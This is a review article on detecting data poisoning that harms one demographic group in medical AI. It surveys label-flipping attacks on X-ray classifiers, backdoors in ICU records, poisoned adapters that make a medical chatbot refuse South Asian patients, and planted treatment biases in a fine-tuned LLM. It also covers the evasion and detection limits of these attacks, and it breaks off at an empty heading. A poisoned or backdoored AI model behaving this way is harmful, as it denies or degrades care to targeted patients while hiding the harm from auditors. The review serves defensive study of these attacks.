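# Detecting Data Poisoning That Harms One Demographic Group in Medical AI

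## What group-targeted poisoning is and what it means to detect it

Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration of a machine-learning model's training examples, or of the documents it retrieves, so that it produces wrong or harmful output. Group-targeted poisoning aims to worsen the model's performance for one group of people while leaving it unchanged for everyone else. In one experiment in *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2024), Kulkarni, Chan and colleagues trained a model to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. Before training, they took the X-rays labelled as pneumonia from patients aged up to 20 and changed a share of the labels to "no finding", without altering the images. The model then missed pneumonia in young patients more often, while its performance across all patients held up.

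The attack required write access to the labels and a way to tell which X-rays came from young patients. The second requirement is easier to meet because, as Kulkarni and colleagues point out, earlier studies found that neural networks can infer a patient's demographic traits from the image alone.

### How poison gets in

Developers of medical AI often start with a model that someone else has trained on general material, then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, specialised dataset. The pneumonia network, for instance, was trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs, before it processed any X-rays. In both rounds of training, the software measures the gap between the model's answer and the recorded label, then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to narrow that gap. A false label therefore shifts the parameters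 towards a false answer, and the basic procedure includes no check for whether a label is true.

Language models go through more rounds of training. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, treat pre-training, fine-tuning and preference alignment (further training on judgements about which answers people prefer) as separate openings for an attacker. Clinical researchers also build on each other's models. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* gives as examples BioBERT, trained on biomedical articles, and GatorTRON, trained on de-identified patient records. Poisoning a shared model like these can affect everyone who adapts it.

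An attacker can poison a retrieval system without changing its parameters. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang et al., 2026) describes the standard design. An encoder turns the user's question and each stored document into vectors, lists of numbers that are close together when the texts have similar meanings. The system retrieves the few documents closest to the question, and a language model writes an answer from the question, those documents and a standing instruction. A single poisoned document can affect answers as soon as the system retrieves it, with no training run. In this basic design, its effect ends once someone deletes it.

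NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attackers by what they control: the training data, the labels, the model's parameters, the source code, or the inputs at the time of use. What an attacker controls depends largely on their role.

An outsider has no account with the hospital or the developer, and mostly has to publish something and wait for a crawler to collect it. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda (2026)* concludes that third parties can get poison into web-scale training data at a practical scale, and that languages with less text online may be easier to saturate. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks (2025)* raises the same concern for medicine, but it studies medical misinformation rather than harm to a group of patients. For attacks on a retrieval system, Tran and colleagues regard "insert-only" access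 as the realistic assumption, meaning that the outsider can add a page to a public site that the document store copies but cannot read or delete what the store already holds. A hospital's own fine-tuning records are harder to reach from outside. In *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026) describe a scenario in which recruits attend real appointments with scripted histories, but they have low confidence in it.

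Contributors have a legitimate role in supplying data or models, such as a hospital that sends scans to a shared dataset, a firm that labels them, or a vendor that ships a pretrained model or the retriever in a retrieval system. Abtahi and colleagues calculate that if 50 institutions pool 20,000 records each, one institution would need to send only 250 poisoned records, or 0.025% of the total. Some consortia use federated learning, in which each site trains on its own records and shares only the resulting changes to the model, so the other sites never see those records.

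Insiders work at the hospital, and the same paper lists radiology technicians, pathology staff, people who write in patient records, data analysts and research coordinators among them. All of them can add or change records as part of their job, so they can poison the data without access to the model's code, the training machines or the deployed system. Where a retrieval system searches patient records or local guidelines, anyone who edits those texts can also influence the system.

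Abtahi and colleagues describe a hypothetical insider who adds about 250 poisoned images to a training set of a million, causing a radiology model to miss early lung cancers in particular demographic groups. The number 250 comes from experiments with backdoors, where misbehaviour depends on a planted signal, so it is weak evidence of how many records an attack on a naturally occurring group would need.

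### Four things an attacker may want

Poisoning attacks differ in which inputs the attacker wants the model to get wrong.

| Inputs the attacker wants wrong | Usual name | Inputs that should stay right | Must someone alter the input at the time of use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | Availability attack | None in particular | No |
| One or a few chosen cases | Targeted attack | Every other case | No |
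| Any input that carries a planted signal | Backdoor | Every input without the signal | Yes |
| Everyone in an existing group | Subpopulation attack | Everyone outside the group | No |

*Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) introduced the subpopulation attack and placed it between the availability attack and the targeted attack. An availability attack makes the model fail for everyone, which NIST says ordinary performance figures usually reveal. A targeted attack on one person affects hardly anyone. A subpopulation attack is dangerous when the group is large enough for the harm to matter but small enough that average performance doesn't reveal it.

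Backdoors need a separate comparison because much of the evidence about poisoning comes from them. The attacker adds a trigger to some training examples, such as a small mark in the corner of an image, and must later get the same mark onto any input they want the model to get wrong. An input joins the triggered group only when someone adds the mark, and *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI (2026)* describes this group as a subpopulation that the adversary constructs.

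Children's X-rays show a smaller chest with different proportions from an adult's. A network can learn these features during training even if no one records the patient's age. The flipped labels then teach it to label signs of pneumonia in a chest with these features as "no finding". Any child X-rayed later can trigger the error, so the attacker needs no further access to the hospital. Jagielski and colleagues saw this mechanism outside medicine, in a model that predicted gender from photographs of faces. They could make it less accurate for people of a chosen race and age, even though it received only pixels. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) calls this an identity trigger, after the mathematical function that returns its input unchanged.

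Inspecting inputs as they arrive may catch a backdoor trigger, but it doesn't help against group-targeted poisoning, because the inputs contain nothing foreign. A defender can instead test the model on one group after another, since a hospital usually has its patients' age and sex on file. A trigger, by contrast, is secret, and *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* treats a backdoor as stealthy for as long as nobody finds it.

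### The definition, worked once

Jagielski and colleagues specify an attack by a set of poisoned examples, $D_p$, and a filter, $F$. The filter is a rule that returns 1 for a person in the chosen group and 0 for anyone else. Write $f_{\text{clean}}$ for the model that a training procedure produces from the clean data, and $f_{\text{pois}}$ for the model that the same procedure produces once $D_p$ is mixed in. Then

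$$\text{target damage} = \Pr\big[f_{\text{pois}}(x) \neq y \mid F(x) = 1\big] - \Pr\big[f_{\text{clean}}(x) \neq y \mid F(x) = 1\big]$$

and collateral damage is the same expression with $F(x) = 0$. Here $x$ is a person drawn at random from the population and $y$ is the true answer for that person. Each $\Pr$ is the expected error of one model: the chance that it gets such a person wrong, given which side of the filter the person falls on. Target damage is thus the poisoned model's error rate inside the group minus the clean model's error rate inside the same group. The authors estimate both quantities on test cases that played no part in building the attack, so a successful attack has to carry over to new members of the group. Their formula has the attacker adding examples. For label flipping in existing records, as in the pneumonia experiment, the altered dataset takes the place of the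 clean data with $D_p$ added.

Take an invented test on 1,000 patients, of whom 100 are children, 40 of them with pneumonia.

| | Clean model | Poisoned model |
|---|---|---|
| Sick children the model calls healthy (of 40) | 6 | 28 |
| Healthy children the model calls sick (of 60) | 4 | 2 |
| All errors among children (of 100) | 10 | 30 |
| All errors among adults (of 900) | 90 | 99 |

The error rate among children rises from 10% to 30%, a target damage of 0.20. Among adults it rises from 10% to 11%, a collateral damage of 0.01. The overall error rate rises from 10% to 12.9% because children make up a tenth of the test set.

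The definition requires both the clean model and the poisoned one. A researcher can train the clean model for comparison, but a hospital that has bought the poisoned model sees only the error rates in the right-hand column, 30% in children and 11% in adults. The hospital can measure that gap but not the target damage, because it does not know how well the clean model would have done on the same children.

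The filter does not have to select a demographic group. Jagielski and colleagues selected some groups by recorded traits and others by using an algorithm to cluster examples that a neural network represents in similar ways. With two poisoned examples for every group member in the training data, the worst-hit group by recorded traits in the face experiment suffered a target damage of 0.40, and the worst-hit cluster 0.56. In a test that predicted income from census data, the figures were 0.25 and 0.67. The larger figures are therefore for clusters, which may or may not match a category on a hospital form. The harm to named groups was still serious, with the income model's accuracy for Black women who had finished high school falling from 91.4% to 76.7%.

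### Which error counts

Target damage counts all mistakes equally, although some matter more than others in medicine. The false negative rate is the share of patients with the disease whom the model classifies as healthy. Among the children in the invented example, it rises from 6 in 40 (15%) to 28 in 40 (70%), a much larger change than the target damage of 0.20. This is partly because the poisoned model classifies almost every child as healthy and so raises fewer false alarms, and that reduction partly offsets the additional missed cases in the error count.

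The false omission rate is the share of patients the model labels healthy who are actually ill. The clean model labels 62 children healthy, of whom 6 (10%) are ill. The poisoned model labels 86 healthy, of whom 28 (33%) are ill. This rate is the more direct figure for a doctor deciding whether to send a child home, but it also depends on how common the disease is, so two hospitals can get different values from the same model.

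AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. AUROC does not depend on the threshold used to turn scores into decisions. Suppose poison lowers every child's score by the same amount. The children's ranking stays the same, and so does their AUROC, but more sick children fall below the threshold and are missed. Kulkarni and colleagues therefore treat AUROC as a general indicator and use the false negative and false omission rates to look for missed diagnoses.

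### Three meanings of "detect"

Detecting this kind of poisoning can mean noticing that a group is being harmed, establishing that someone caused the harm on purpose, or finding the records that caused it. Success at one does not guarantee success at the others.

To notice harm to one group, testers need enough reliably labeled test cases from that group, and they must examine its results separately. A model that has learned false answers will score well on a test that contains the same false answers. Kulkarni and colleagues poisoned both the training data and the validation data, which developers use to monitor training, but kept their final test sets clean. They call the resulting bias "undetectable", meaning that the overall figures do not reveal it, but they measured the harm by splitting the results by age and sex, and they recommend subgroup analysis. Jagielski and colleagues also think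 that a diverse, carefully annotated validation set might expose an attack if the tester knows which groups to check. The remaining disagreement is over how often testers will have such a set and check the right group.

Establishing intent is harder, because medical AI treats groups unequally even without an attacker. *Bias Evaluation and Mitigation in Retrieval-Augmented Medical Question-Answering Systems (2025)* found significant demographic disparities in ordinary retrieval systems. A gap could therefore result from sabotage, careless labelling or a shortage of data about the group. Abtahi and colleagues expect hospitals to mistake an attack for a familiar health disparity and lose months or years as a result, though their time estimates rest on expert judgement, not recorded incidents. They are more hopeful about comparing models from different vendors and dates, reasoning that a poisoned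 model will disagree with the others about particular patients, but they describe this proposal as unvalidated. Even if it works, disagreement would show only that one model is unusual, and an investigator would still have to find out why.

A theorem and the failure of some filters both suggest that poisoned records are hard to find. Jagielski and colleagues consider a population with $k$ separate subgroups and a learner that decides each subgroup's answer from that subgroup's examples alone. They prove that, with $n$ training examples, some attack using at most $n/k$ poisoned examples makes the learner more likely than not to return a model other than the clean one. Intuitively, once there are as many false examples as true ones, the data alone can't be used to tell which are which. They also note that real models may not learn this way, that some groups proved hard to attack, and that the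 theorem covers only automatic defences that take no human input.

The more optimistic proposals look to outside information, which could break the tie. NIST calls targeted poisoning "notoriously challenging to defend against" and suggests access controls, data sanitisation and provenance records to reduce the risk. *Phantom Transfer (2026)* reports poison that evades dataset-level defences, and recommends auditing the model itself and verifying the data's origin. For retrieval systems, Tran and colleagues review methods that trace a bad answer back to the document behind it. They warn that tracing can lose accuracy when the poison is paraphrased or works in combination with harmless documents, and that it mostly explains failures after they happen.

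## The case that the attacks go unnoticed: medical classifiers

A medical classifier takes in a scan or a patient's record and returns a diagnosis or a risk. Developers usually judge it by a few figures averaged over a test set, and a small group has little influence on an average. Let $\pi$ be the group's share of the test cases, $T$ the target damage and $C$ the collateral damage. The overall error rate then rises by

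$$\Delta = \pi T + (1-\pi)\,C$$

If the attack harms nobody outside the group, $C$ is zero and the rise cannot exceed $\pi$, even if the model misclassifies every member of the group.

*Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) gives the same bound for a model that recognises vehicles by their sound. Trucks made up about 3% of its training recordings. The researchers relabelled 48 truck recordings as cars, 0.5% of the training set. The model then classified 95.7% of trucks as cars, yet its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. The paper calculates that misclassifying nearly all the trucks should lower overall accuracy by at most about 2.9 percentage points, which is less than the normal variation between training runs. Trucks are a class the model predicts rather than a demographic group, but the bound also applies to a group that makes up 3% of a hospital's patients.

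Kulkarni and colleagues add that medical labels are already unreliable. Doctors disagree about the same image and automatic labelling tools make mistakes, so a false label does not stand out. A developer who tests the model only on data from the same poisoned source, and looks only at the usual summary scores, would have no reason to suspect an attack.

### The chest X-ray study

Kulkarni and colleagues ran the most detailed medical test of this argument, using 26,684 frontal chest X-rays from a public pneumonia-detection competition. They kept 5,520 for testing and split the rest into about 18,500 training images and 2,660 validation images. They made this split in five different ways, so each version of the attack produced five models.

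They attacked 17 groups, one at a time: two sexes, five age bands, and the ten combinations of sex and age. For each group they changed 0, 5, 10, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the pneumonia labels in the training and validation sets, but none in the test set. Even the 100% rate can affect only a small share of the data. For example, patients aged up to 20 supplied about 1,070 training images, or 6%, and the attack relabeled only those marked as pneumonia. Within the group, however, the high rates are drastic, and an attacker would need access to most of its positive cases.

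To compare groups, the researchers defined a vulnerability score, $\nu$. At each flipping rate $r$ they took the group's false negative rate and subtracted the false negative rate of the whole test set. They then fitted an S-shaped curve to these differences:

$$f(r) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a+\nu r)}}$$

Here $a$ sets the curve's starting height and $\nu$ its steepness. A positive $\nu$ means the group falls further behind the overall figure as the attacker flips more labels. The score is useful for ranking groups, but it doesn't translate into a number of missed patients.

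The table gives each group's score when that group was the target. The researchers used CheXpert and MIMIC, two much larger X-ray collections, only for testing.

| Targeted group | Share of training images | $\nu$, original test set | $\nu$, CheXpert | $\nu$, MIMIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 44% | 3.91 | 3.18 | 3.12 |
| Male | 56% | 3.59 | 3.10 | 3.40 |
| Aged 0–20 | 6% | 3.85 | −0.87 | −0.08 |
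| Aged 20–40 | 25% | 3.11 | 2.03 | 1.48 |
| Aged 40–60 | 44% | 0.94 | 1.90 | 1.70 |
| Aged 60–80 | 24% | 2.54 | 2.45 | 2.41 |

All six groups fell behind on the original test set. Among the age bands, the youngest patients fell behind most and those aged 40 to 60 least. The age result held when the researchers repeated the experiment with two other network designs, but the result for sex did not. Female patients had the higher score with the first design, but male patients did with the other two (4.31 against 3.70, and 5.48 against 3.46). The study therefore does not establish which sex is easier to harm.

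Kulkarni and colleagues call the attacks highly selective. When they targeted female patients, for example, the score for male patients was −3.91, exactly the negative of the female score. But $\nu$ compares each group with an average that includes both sexes, so when one sex falls behind that average, the other moves ahead of it, even if its own error rate stayed the same or rose slightly. A negative score is therefore weak evidence that the attack did not harm a group.

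The harm also spread between similar groups. Poisoning the labels of patients aged 60 to 80 gave those aged 40 to 60 a score of 1.74. Poisoning the labels of males aged up to 20 gave them a score of 3.16 and females of the same age 2.45. Poisoning the labels of females aged up to 20 missed its target, giving them a score of −0.18 and the young males 1.99. One possible reason is that the network learned to recognise a young chest more readily than a young female chest. The −0.18 score is uncertain, though, because the test set held only 137 images of females in that age band.

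#### Transfer to other hospitals' X-rays

After removing side views and images without demographic data, the researchers had 191,023 X-rays from CheXpert and 230,711 from MIMIC. The models they had trained on poisoned competition data showed the same bias by sex on both collections. The bias against patients aged 60 to 80 also carried over almost unchanged, although this group made up 23% of the original data and about 40% of the new collections. A hospital that adopts a poisoned model can therefore expose its own patients to the same bias. By the formula above, the same damage to the targeted group would raise the overall error rate more where that group is larger, so an attack that was invisible at the developer's site could be easier to see at a hospital with older patients.

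The attack on the youngest patients did not transfer to the two external collections, because neither includes children. The few patients in their 0–20 band scored much like those aged 20 to 40.

The case for transfer is weaker under the false omission rate. By that measure, the 60–80 group scored 2.06 on the original test set but −1.83 on CheXpert and −0.43 on MIMIC. The false omission rate depends on how common the disease is in each group, which may explain the reversal. Kulkarni and colleagues say the two measures agree, which is true for sex but not for this age group.

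The study supports no conclusion about patients over 80, because only 50 test images came from them and the researchers left their results out of the main analysis. The group's score was only 0.89 even though its average false negative rate was far from the overall rate, which shows that the measure is unreliable with few cases. In both external collections, 16% of the images came from people over 80.

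#### What "undetectable" means in the study

Here, "unnoticed" mainly means that statistical tests showed no significant effect on the overall model. When the label-flipping rate for female patients rose from 0 to 75%, their false negative and false omission rates rose significantly, but the overall model's performance did not change significantly. The same was true for patients aged up to 20. Neither group's own AUROC changed significantly, so a tester who examined the right group but looked only at AUROC could also have missed the harm.

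A finding of no significant change doesn't show that the overall error stayed the same, because with five models for each setting, a moderate rise could fail to reach significance. An unchanged overall error is most plausible for attacks on the youngest patients, who made up 8% of the test set. Female patients made up 41%, so a large increase in their missed cases should also raise the overall number, unless the model missed fewer male patients.

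Kulkarni and colleagues also did not try to detect the poisoning. They did not search for suspicious labels or compare their models with independently trained ones, and they leave defences to future work.

### Whether the image reveals the group

A network can learn a separate rule for one group only if its input shows who belongs to that group. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, express this with a standard identity of probability:

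$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{a} p(y \mid x, a)\, p(a \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $y$ the diagnosis and $a$ the group, and $p(a \mid x)$ is the probability that the patient belongs to group $a$, given the image. If the image makes the group obvious, this probability is close to 1 for one group, and the network can apply that group's rule alone, including any errors learned from false labels. If the group is hard to tell from the image, the network has to blend all the groups' rules, and the correct labels from the other groups outweigh the false ones.

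They tested the idea on eleven pairings of a medical image dataset with a patient trait. For each pairing, they changed 25% of one group's positive labels to negative, trained ten models on the altered labels and ten on the clean ones, and tested them all on clean data. They were simulating doctors who underdiagnose a group rather than an attacker, but both involve the same kind of label flipping.

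Jones and Glocker measured how clearly the images showed the trait by training other networks to predict it. The AUROC of these networks ranged from 0.642 for sex in retina photographs to 0.986 for sex in the MIMIC chest X-rays. In the five pairings below 0.9, all of them retina or skin images, the false labels caused no significant loss of accuracy for either group. One of these was darker skin in skin photographs, at 0.891. Above 0.9, the mislabelled group lost more accuracy as the trait became easier to predict, and the other group was mostly unharmed. The exception was sex in the MIMIC X-rays, where the correctly labelled group also lost accuracy. Jones and Glocker think the network had learned the sexes separately there, which left it with fewer examples of each to learn from.

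This limits how far the chest X-ray results apply. An attacker may find it much harder to single out women in a retina model than in a chest X-ray model. However, all six pairings above 0.9 were chest X-rays, so something else about chest X-rays, or about those collections, could account for part of the difference. An attacker could also flip more than a quarter of the labels.

*Towards Fair Medical AI* (Zheng, Jacobs and colleagues, 2025) came closer to isolating the cause because it varied how visible the trait was while keeping the scans and the task the same. It used CT scans from a lung cancer screening trial, with 10,299 patients for training and 2,199 for testing. A pretrained model turned each scan into a list of 1,408 numbers, from which a simple classifier predicted cancer within one or two years. Another simple classifier identified the patient's sex from the same numbers almost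 perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.999.

Zheng and colleagues then flipped between 0 and 100% of the cancer labels for one sex. As they flipped more labels, the difference between the sexes in the true positive rate (the share of cancers the model catches) approached its maximum of 1. They repeated the attack after processing the numbers to remove signs of age and sex, which cut the AUROC for guessing sex to 0.669. The difference in true positive rate then never exceeded 0.046 for one-year predictions. This is good evidence that the attack depends on the group being identifiable from the numbers.

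The study is weaker evidence that the attack would go unnoticed. The researchers judged the attack by the difference between the sexes, not by overall accuracy. They also describe the label flips as random, not restricted to patients who had cancer. Few people in a screening trial develop cancer within a year, so most random flips would relabel healthy people as cancer cases. A model trained on those labels would produce widespread false alarms for one sex, which even a basic accuracy figure would show.

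### An attack on intensive-care records

Classifiers that work on patient records have received less study. In *Exploiting Missing Value Patterns for a Backdoor Attack on Machine Learning Models*, Joe, Park and colleagues (2022) attacked models that use data from the first 48 hours of intensive care to predict whether a patient will die in hospital. Emergency records have many gaps, and the researchers used a particular pattern of gaps to trigger a backdoor. They could make a model predict death for patients who survived, or survival for patients who died.

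They scored the models by the area under the precision-recall curve, which runs from 0 to 1 like AUROC but suits rare outcomes better. Random guessing would score 0.115, because 11.5% of the test patients died. In an attack on patients in general, poisoning 2% of the training records lowered the score by up to 0.45 on records containing the trigger and by about 0.01 on average on ordinary records.

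In another test, the researchers poisoned only the records of patients who weighed more than 80 kg, but the trigger also worked on lighter patients. To confine the effect to heavier patients, the researchers also had to alter lighter patients' records. They describe this version as a threat where the attacker fully controls the dataset before its release. Under this version, most of the models did worse than random guessing on heavier patients whose records contained the trigger.

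This result concerns a patient group combined with a trigger. As with any backdoor, no patient is harmed until someone puts the trigger into that patient's record, so splitting ordinary test results by weight would not reveal the attack. The experiment shows that a backdoor in health records can be hard to notice, but not that an attacker can lastingly worsen a model for everyone above a certain weight.

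The backdoor also became easier to notice as the attacker poisoned more records. When Joe and colleagues raised the poisoned share to 5% in the attack that concealed deaths, performance on ordinary records dropped. Patients who died made up only 13.5% of the training records, and the attack relabelled so many of them that too few remained for the model to learn from.

### Experiments outside medicine

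Much of the case for stealth goes back to 2020 experiments by Jagielski and colleagues, none of which used medical data. They measured the harm to the groups they targeted, such as Black women in the income model, and the harm to everyone else. The attacks added one poisoned example for each group member in the training data, and the results were averaged over the five worst-hit clusters for each model. Six of the seven models they report lost at most 1.4 percentage points of accuracy outside the targeted clusters. The seventh, a large face-recognition model, lost 2.9 points outside the clusters and 38.5 points inside them. The attacks on that model needed only about 38 poisoned images on average, added to a training set of 7,000.

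These results are for the worst-hit groups, so they show what an attacker can achieve by choosing a target well, not what happens to a typical group. Some also rest on very few people. In another face model, accuracy for people over 60 whom the dataset classes as Latino or Middle Eastern fell from 100% to 60%. The worst-hit group lost exactly 40 points at all three poisoning levels, which suggests that the test set included only a handful of its members. White people aged 30 to 45, a larger group, lost 15.2 points.

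More recent work shows that severe harm to a large group can be conspicuous. Chan and Tong (2025), in *Adversarial Bias*, attacked models that predict creditworthiness, drug use and reoffending to make them treat men and women as differently as possible. They measured the gap between the sexes in two rates, the share of actual positives that the model finds and the share of negatives that it wrongly flags, and recorded the larger one. This gap reached 1, the maximum, in four of twelve combinations of dataset and model.

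Chan and Tong's attack added as many poisoned examples as there were original ones. Overall accuracy fell in all twelve combinations, by between 4 and 42 percentage points, and the smallest fall came with the smallest increase in the gap between groups. Chan and Tong describe the attack as stealthy if nobody monitors fairness, but a drop of 20 or 40 points would prompt questions in any hospital, and so would a training set that had doubled in size. An older attack in the same comparison is more worrying, because it widened the gap by 0.336 in a model that predicts reoffending while accuracy fell by only 0.3 points.

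### Which groups are most at risk, and whether model size matters

In the 2020 experiments, larger models were generally easier to harm. With one poisoned example per group member, the average target damage in the five worst-hit clusters was 0.33 for the small model and 0.62 for the large one on everyday photographs, 0.13 and 0.39 on faces, and 0.03 and 0.13 on film reviews. The face test used the same network for both models, with only the last layer trained in one case and all layers in the other, so that comparison partly reflects how much of a pretrained model the developer fine-tunes. This matters for hospitals, which often adapt pretrained models.

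In *Fragile Giants*, Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) compared large and small models in 1,626 poisoning runs on census records, online comments and photographs of celebrities. When they flipped two-thirds of a group's labels, the average damage to that group was 89%, 45% and 22% greater, in relative terms, for the largest models than for the smallest on the three datasets. With half the labels flipped, the small models no longer had an advantage on the photographs. The proposed explanation is that larger models can memorise more unusual examples, which lets them learn a separate rule for a small group without changing their answers for others.

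Model size mattered most for mid-sized groups. For one group of 314 comments, the target damage was 2% in the smallest language model and 82% in a larger one. The smallest groups among the comments and photographs were hard to harm in any model, with average target damage of 4% and 9% respectively, while the largest groups were harmed about equally in every model. The researchers had grouped the comments by subject, such as the religion they mentioned, and not by who wrote them.

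Here too, attacks appear to do more damage when the group is easier to identify from the data. Among groups that made up about 3% of the training data, the highest target damage was around 80% for the census records, 35% for the comments and 25% for the photographs. Gupta and colleagues suggest that this is because census records include a person's sex and ethnicity, while a network has to infer such traits from a photograph. If so, a medical model that receives a patient's age and sex as data fields may be easier to attack than one that receives only an image, though no one in these studies compared the two in medicine.

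Findings differ on whether small groups are safer. Rose, Suya and Evans (2023), in *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, attacked 2,736 groups in an income dataset and found no strong link between a group's size and how hard it was to harm. They used only simple linear models and measured difficulty by how much poison it took to make the model misclassify half the group. Kulkarni and colleagues tried three versions of their vulnerability score on the X-ray groups. With the first two, smaller groups were clearly more vulnerable (rank correlations of −0.87 and −0.89). With the third, which they adopted because it also picked out the groups affected by spillover, the correlation was 0.34 and not significant. The answer therefore depends on how vulnerability is defined as well as on the data.

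A group's description is not a reliable guide to its vulnerability either. Rose and colleagues compared two groups of women in clerical jobs, similar in size, whom the clean model classified perfectly. The groups differed only in whether the census listed the women as "unmarried" or "not in family". Harming the "unmarried" group took poison equal to 2% of the clean training data (about 310 examples), while harming the "not in family" group took 7% (about 1,100).

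The best predictor Rose and colleagues found of a group's vulnerability to poisoning was how much worse a model must fit the clean data as a whole to get that group wrong. When the fit has to worsen only slightly, the correct examples do little to counteract the attack, so the attacker needs less poison. The model's other predictions also change little, so attacks on the most vulnerable groups are likely to be the hardest to detect from overall scores.

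## The case that the attacks go unnoticed: fine-tuned language models

A language model answers in sentences, so it can fail a group of patients without naming the wrong disease. It may refuse to answer them, or tell them to see a doctor when it would give anyone else specific advice. It may also make unsupported assumptions about a patient, or use faulty reasoning to recommend the wrong treatment. Vague advice is especially easy to miss because a tester who marks answers as right or wrong will find nothing false in it.

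The model can also identify the group more easily than an X-ray network can, because the first line of the question usually states the patient's age or sex. Dialect is a less reliable cue, but it works even when nobody mentions ethnicity. In both cases, the patient or doctor sets off the harm by writing normally. By contrast, the backdoors in *BadFair* (2024) and *Anchoring Bias* (2026) harm one group only when the input also contains a planted trigger.

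Language models make stereotyped assumptions even without an attacker. In *Demographic Injection in Medical Language Models under Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion Prompts* (2026), researchers gave 47 models medical questions that contained no demographic details. When they added one sentence asking for attention to diversity and equity, every model sometimes invented a race, age or social situation for the patient, and occasionally this changed the recommended answer. In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (2025), adjusting a model's internal feature linked to Black patients changed its predictions about which patients would become violent. A planted stereotype would be hard to distinguish from these.

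### Two tests on medical models

The only direct evidence on demographic targeting in medical language models comes from two experiments, one on refusals and one on exam questions, and neither involved real patients.

Developers train chat models to refuse dangerous requests, such as those for bomb-making instructions. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2025) shows how an attacker can misuse this training to make models refuse harmless questions connected with a chosen group. The attacker publishes a poisoned adapter, a small set of extra parameters that alters a model's behaviour without changing its original parameters, and other developers build on it.

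For the medical test, the researchers combined a poisoned adapter with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model and trained the combined model to be a version of ChatDoctor, an open-source medical chatbot that asks for the patient's ethnicity at the start. Poison made up 1% of the data in the first round of training. The second round, the medical training, used 10,000 questions and answers between patients and doctors. The chatbot refused 23% of 100 medical questions when the patient was South Asian, and very few of them when the patient had another ethnicity. Because the poison was added before the medical training, a developer who checked every medical example would have found no poison.

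The gap is large, but the test used only 100 questions, so the true refusal rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 16% to 32%. The researchers studied only one ethnic group and one medical chatbot, and they counted refusals without judging the medical quality of the answers.

If South Asian patients made up 5% of users, the overall refusal rate would rise by only about 1.2 percentage points. But refusals are easy to count, and anyone who sorted the conversations by ethnicity would see the difference. The patients would have trouble noticing, because they don't know that the chatbot answers other people.

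Al Mamun and colleagues ran most of their tests outside medicine, with men, the Democratic Party, gamers and lawyers as targets. When 12% of the training data was poisoned, four models refused 88 to 91% of questions related to the target and about 2% of other questions. They still scored close to clean models on helpfulness and safety. With 2% of the data poisoned, one model still refused 68% of the targeted questions.

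Two existing detectors that look for unusual activity inside the model identified conventional backdoors with at least 98% accuracy but caught only 5 to 13% of the planted refusals. The researchers had trained these detectors partly on refusals about men and then tested them on refusals about the Democratic Party. A hospital would likewise have to detect an attack without knowing its target in advance.

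The researchers' explanation is that a model needs to change very little to refuse more often. They measure the change by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when a model's probabilities for its possible replies stay the same and grows as they move apart. Suppose the clean model refuses a question with probability $p_R$ and the attacker wants it to refuse with probability $\alpha$. The smallest change that achieves this is

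$$D(\alpha \,\|\, p_R) = \alpha \ln\frac{\alpha}{p_R} + (1-\alpha)\ln\frac{1-\alpha}{1-p_R}$$

To make the model give some new kind of answer with probability $\alpha$, the attacker must change it by at least $D(\alpha \,\|\, p_S)$, where $p_S$ is the clean model's probability of giving such an answer. Controlling which of those answers the model gives requires a larger change. For $\alpha = 0.23$, the minimum change is 0.53 if the new answer is a refusal and the clean model refuses 1% of the time, and 1.58 if the clean model gives the new kind of answer 0.01% of the time.

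This argument favours refusal only over answers that the clean model would almost never give. A clean model may already give vague advice fairly often, so an attack that makes its advice vaguer for one group could require just as small a change.

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) ran the other medical experiment, in *How to train your model organism*, to create biased models for testing auditing methods. They planted three biases in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion parameters. One version favoured aggressive treatment for young adults, another favoured low-intensity medication for Asian patients, and a third favoured a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis for women. For each bias, they used 1,500 training examples that taught the bias and 500 that taught the model to answer normally for other patients.

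The table shows how often the models chose the biased answer. The figures after training are averages for direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers with one marked as better. The last column gives accuracy on 100 general medical questions as a share of the original model's accuracy, and covers only the models in which the bias took hold.

| Group and planted bias | Before training: group / other patients | After training: group / other patients | Medical accuracy retained |
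|---|---|---|---|
| Young adults, aggressive treatment | 30% / 23% | 63% / 34% | 88% |
| Asian patients, low-intensity medication | 26% / 24% | 65% / 26% | 99% |
| Women, rheumatoid arthritis | 4% / 2% | 86% / 2% | 96% |

The result for Asian patients is close to what an attacker would want. The model chose the low-intensity option much more often for them and hardly more often for anyone else, and its general medical accuracy barely changed. The age bias, by contrast, spread to other patients, and the model lost an eighth of its medical accuracy. With ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the models lost 11% to 26% of their medical accuracy, which a general medical test could reveal.

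These figures count biased choices, some of which were medically correct, so they do not measure the target damage. Wang and colleagues used only 50 test questions for each group and comparison, and they added the patient's race to exam questions that had not mentioned it. They also controlled all the training data. The experiment shows that a medical model can learn a bias against one group while keeping its general accuracy, but not that someone with access to only a few records could cause this.

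Text output also gives a defender evidence to examine. The researchers had another language model investigate each biased model, starting from ten of its biased answers. It was best at identifying the race bias and worst at identifying the age bias. Its success correlated strongly (0.79) with how often the biased model's written explanations cited the patient's group as a reason.

### Dialect and stereotypes outside medicine

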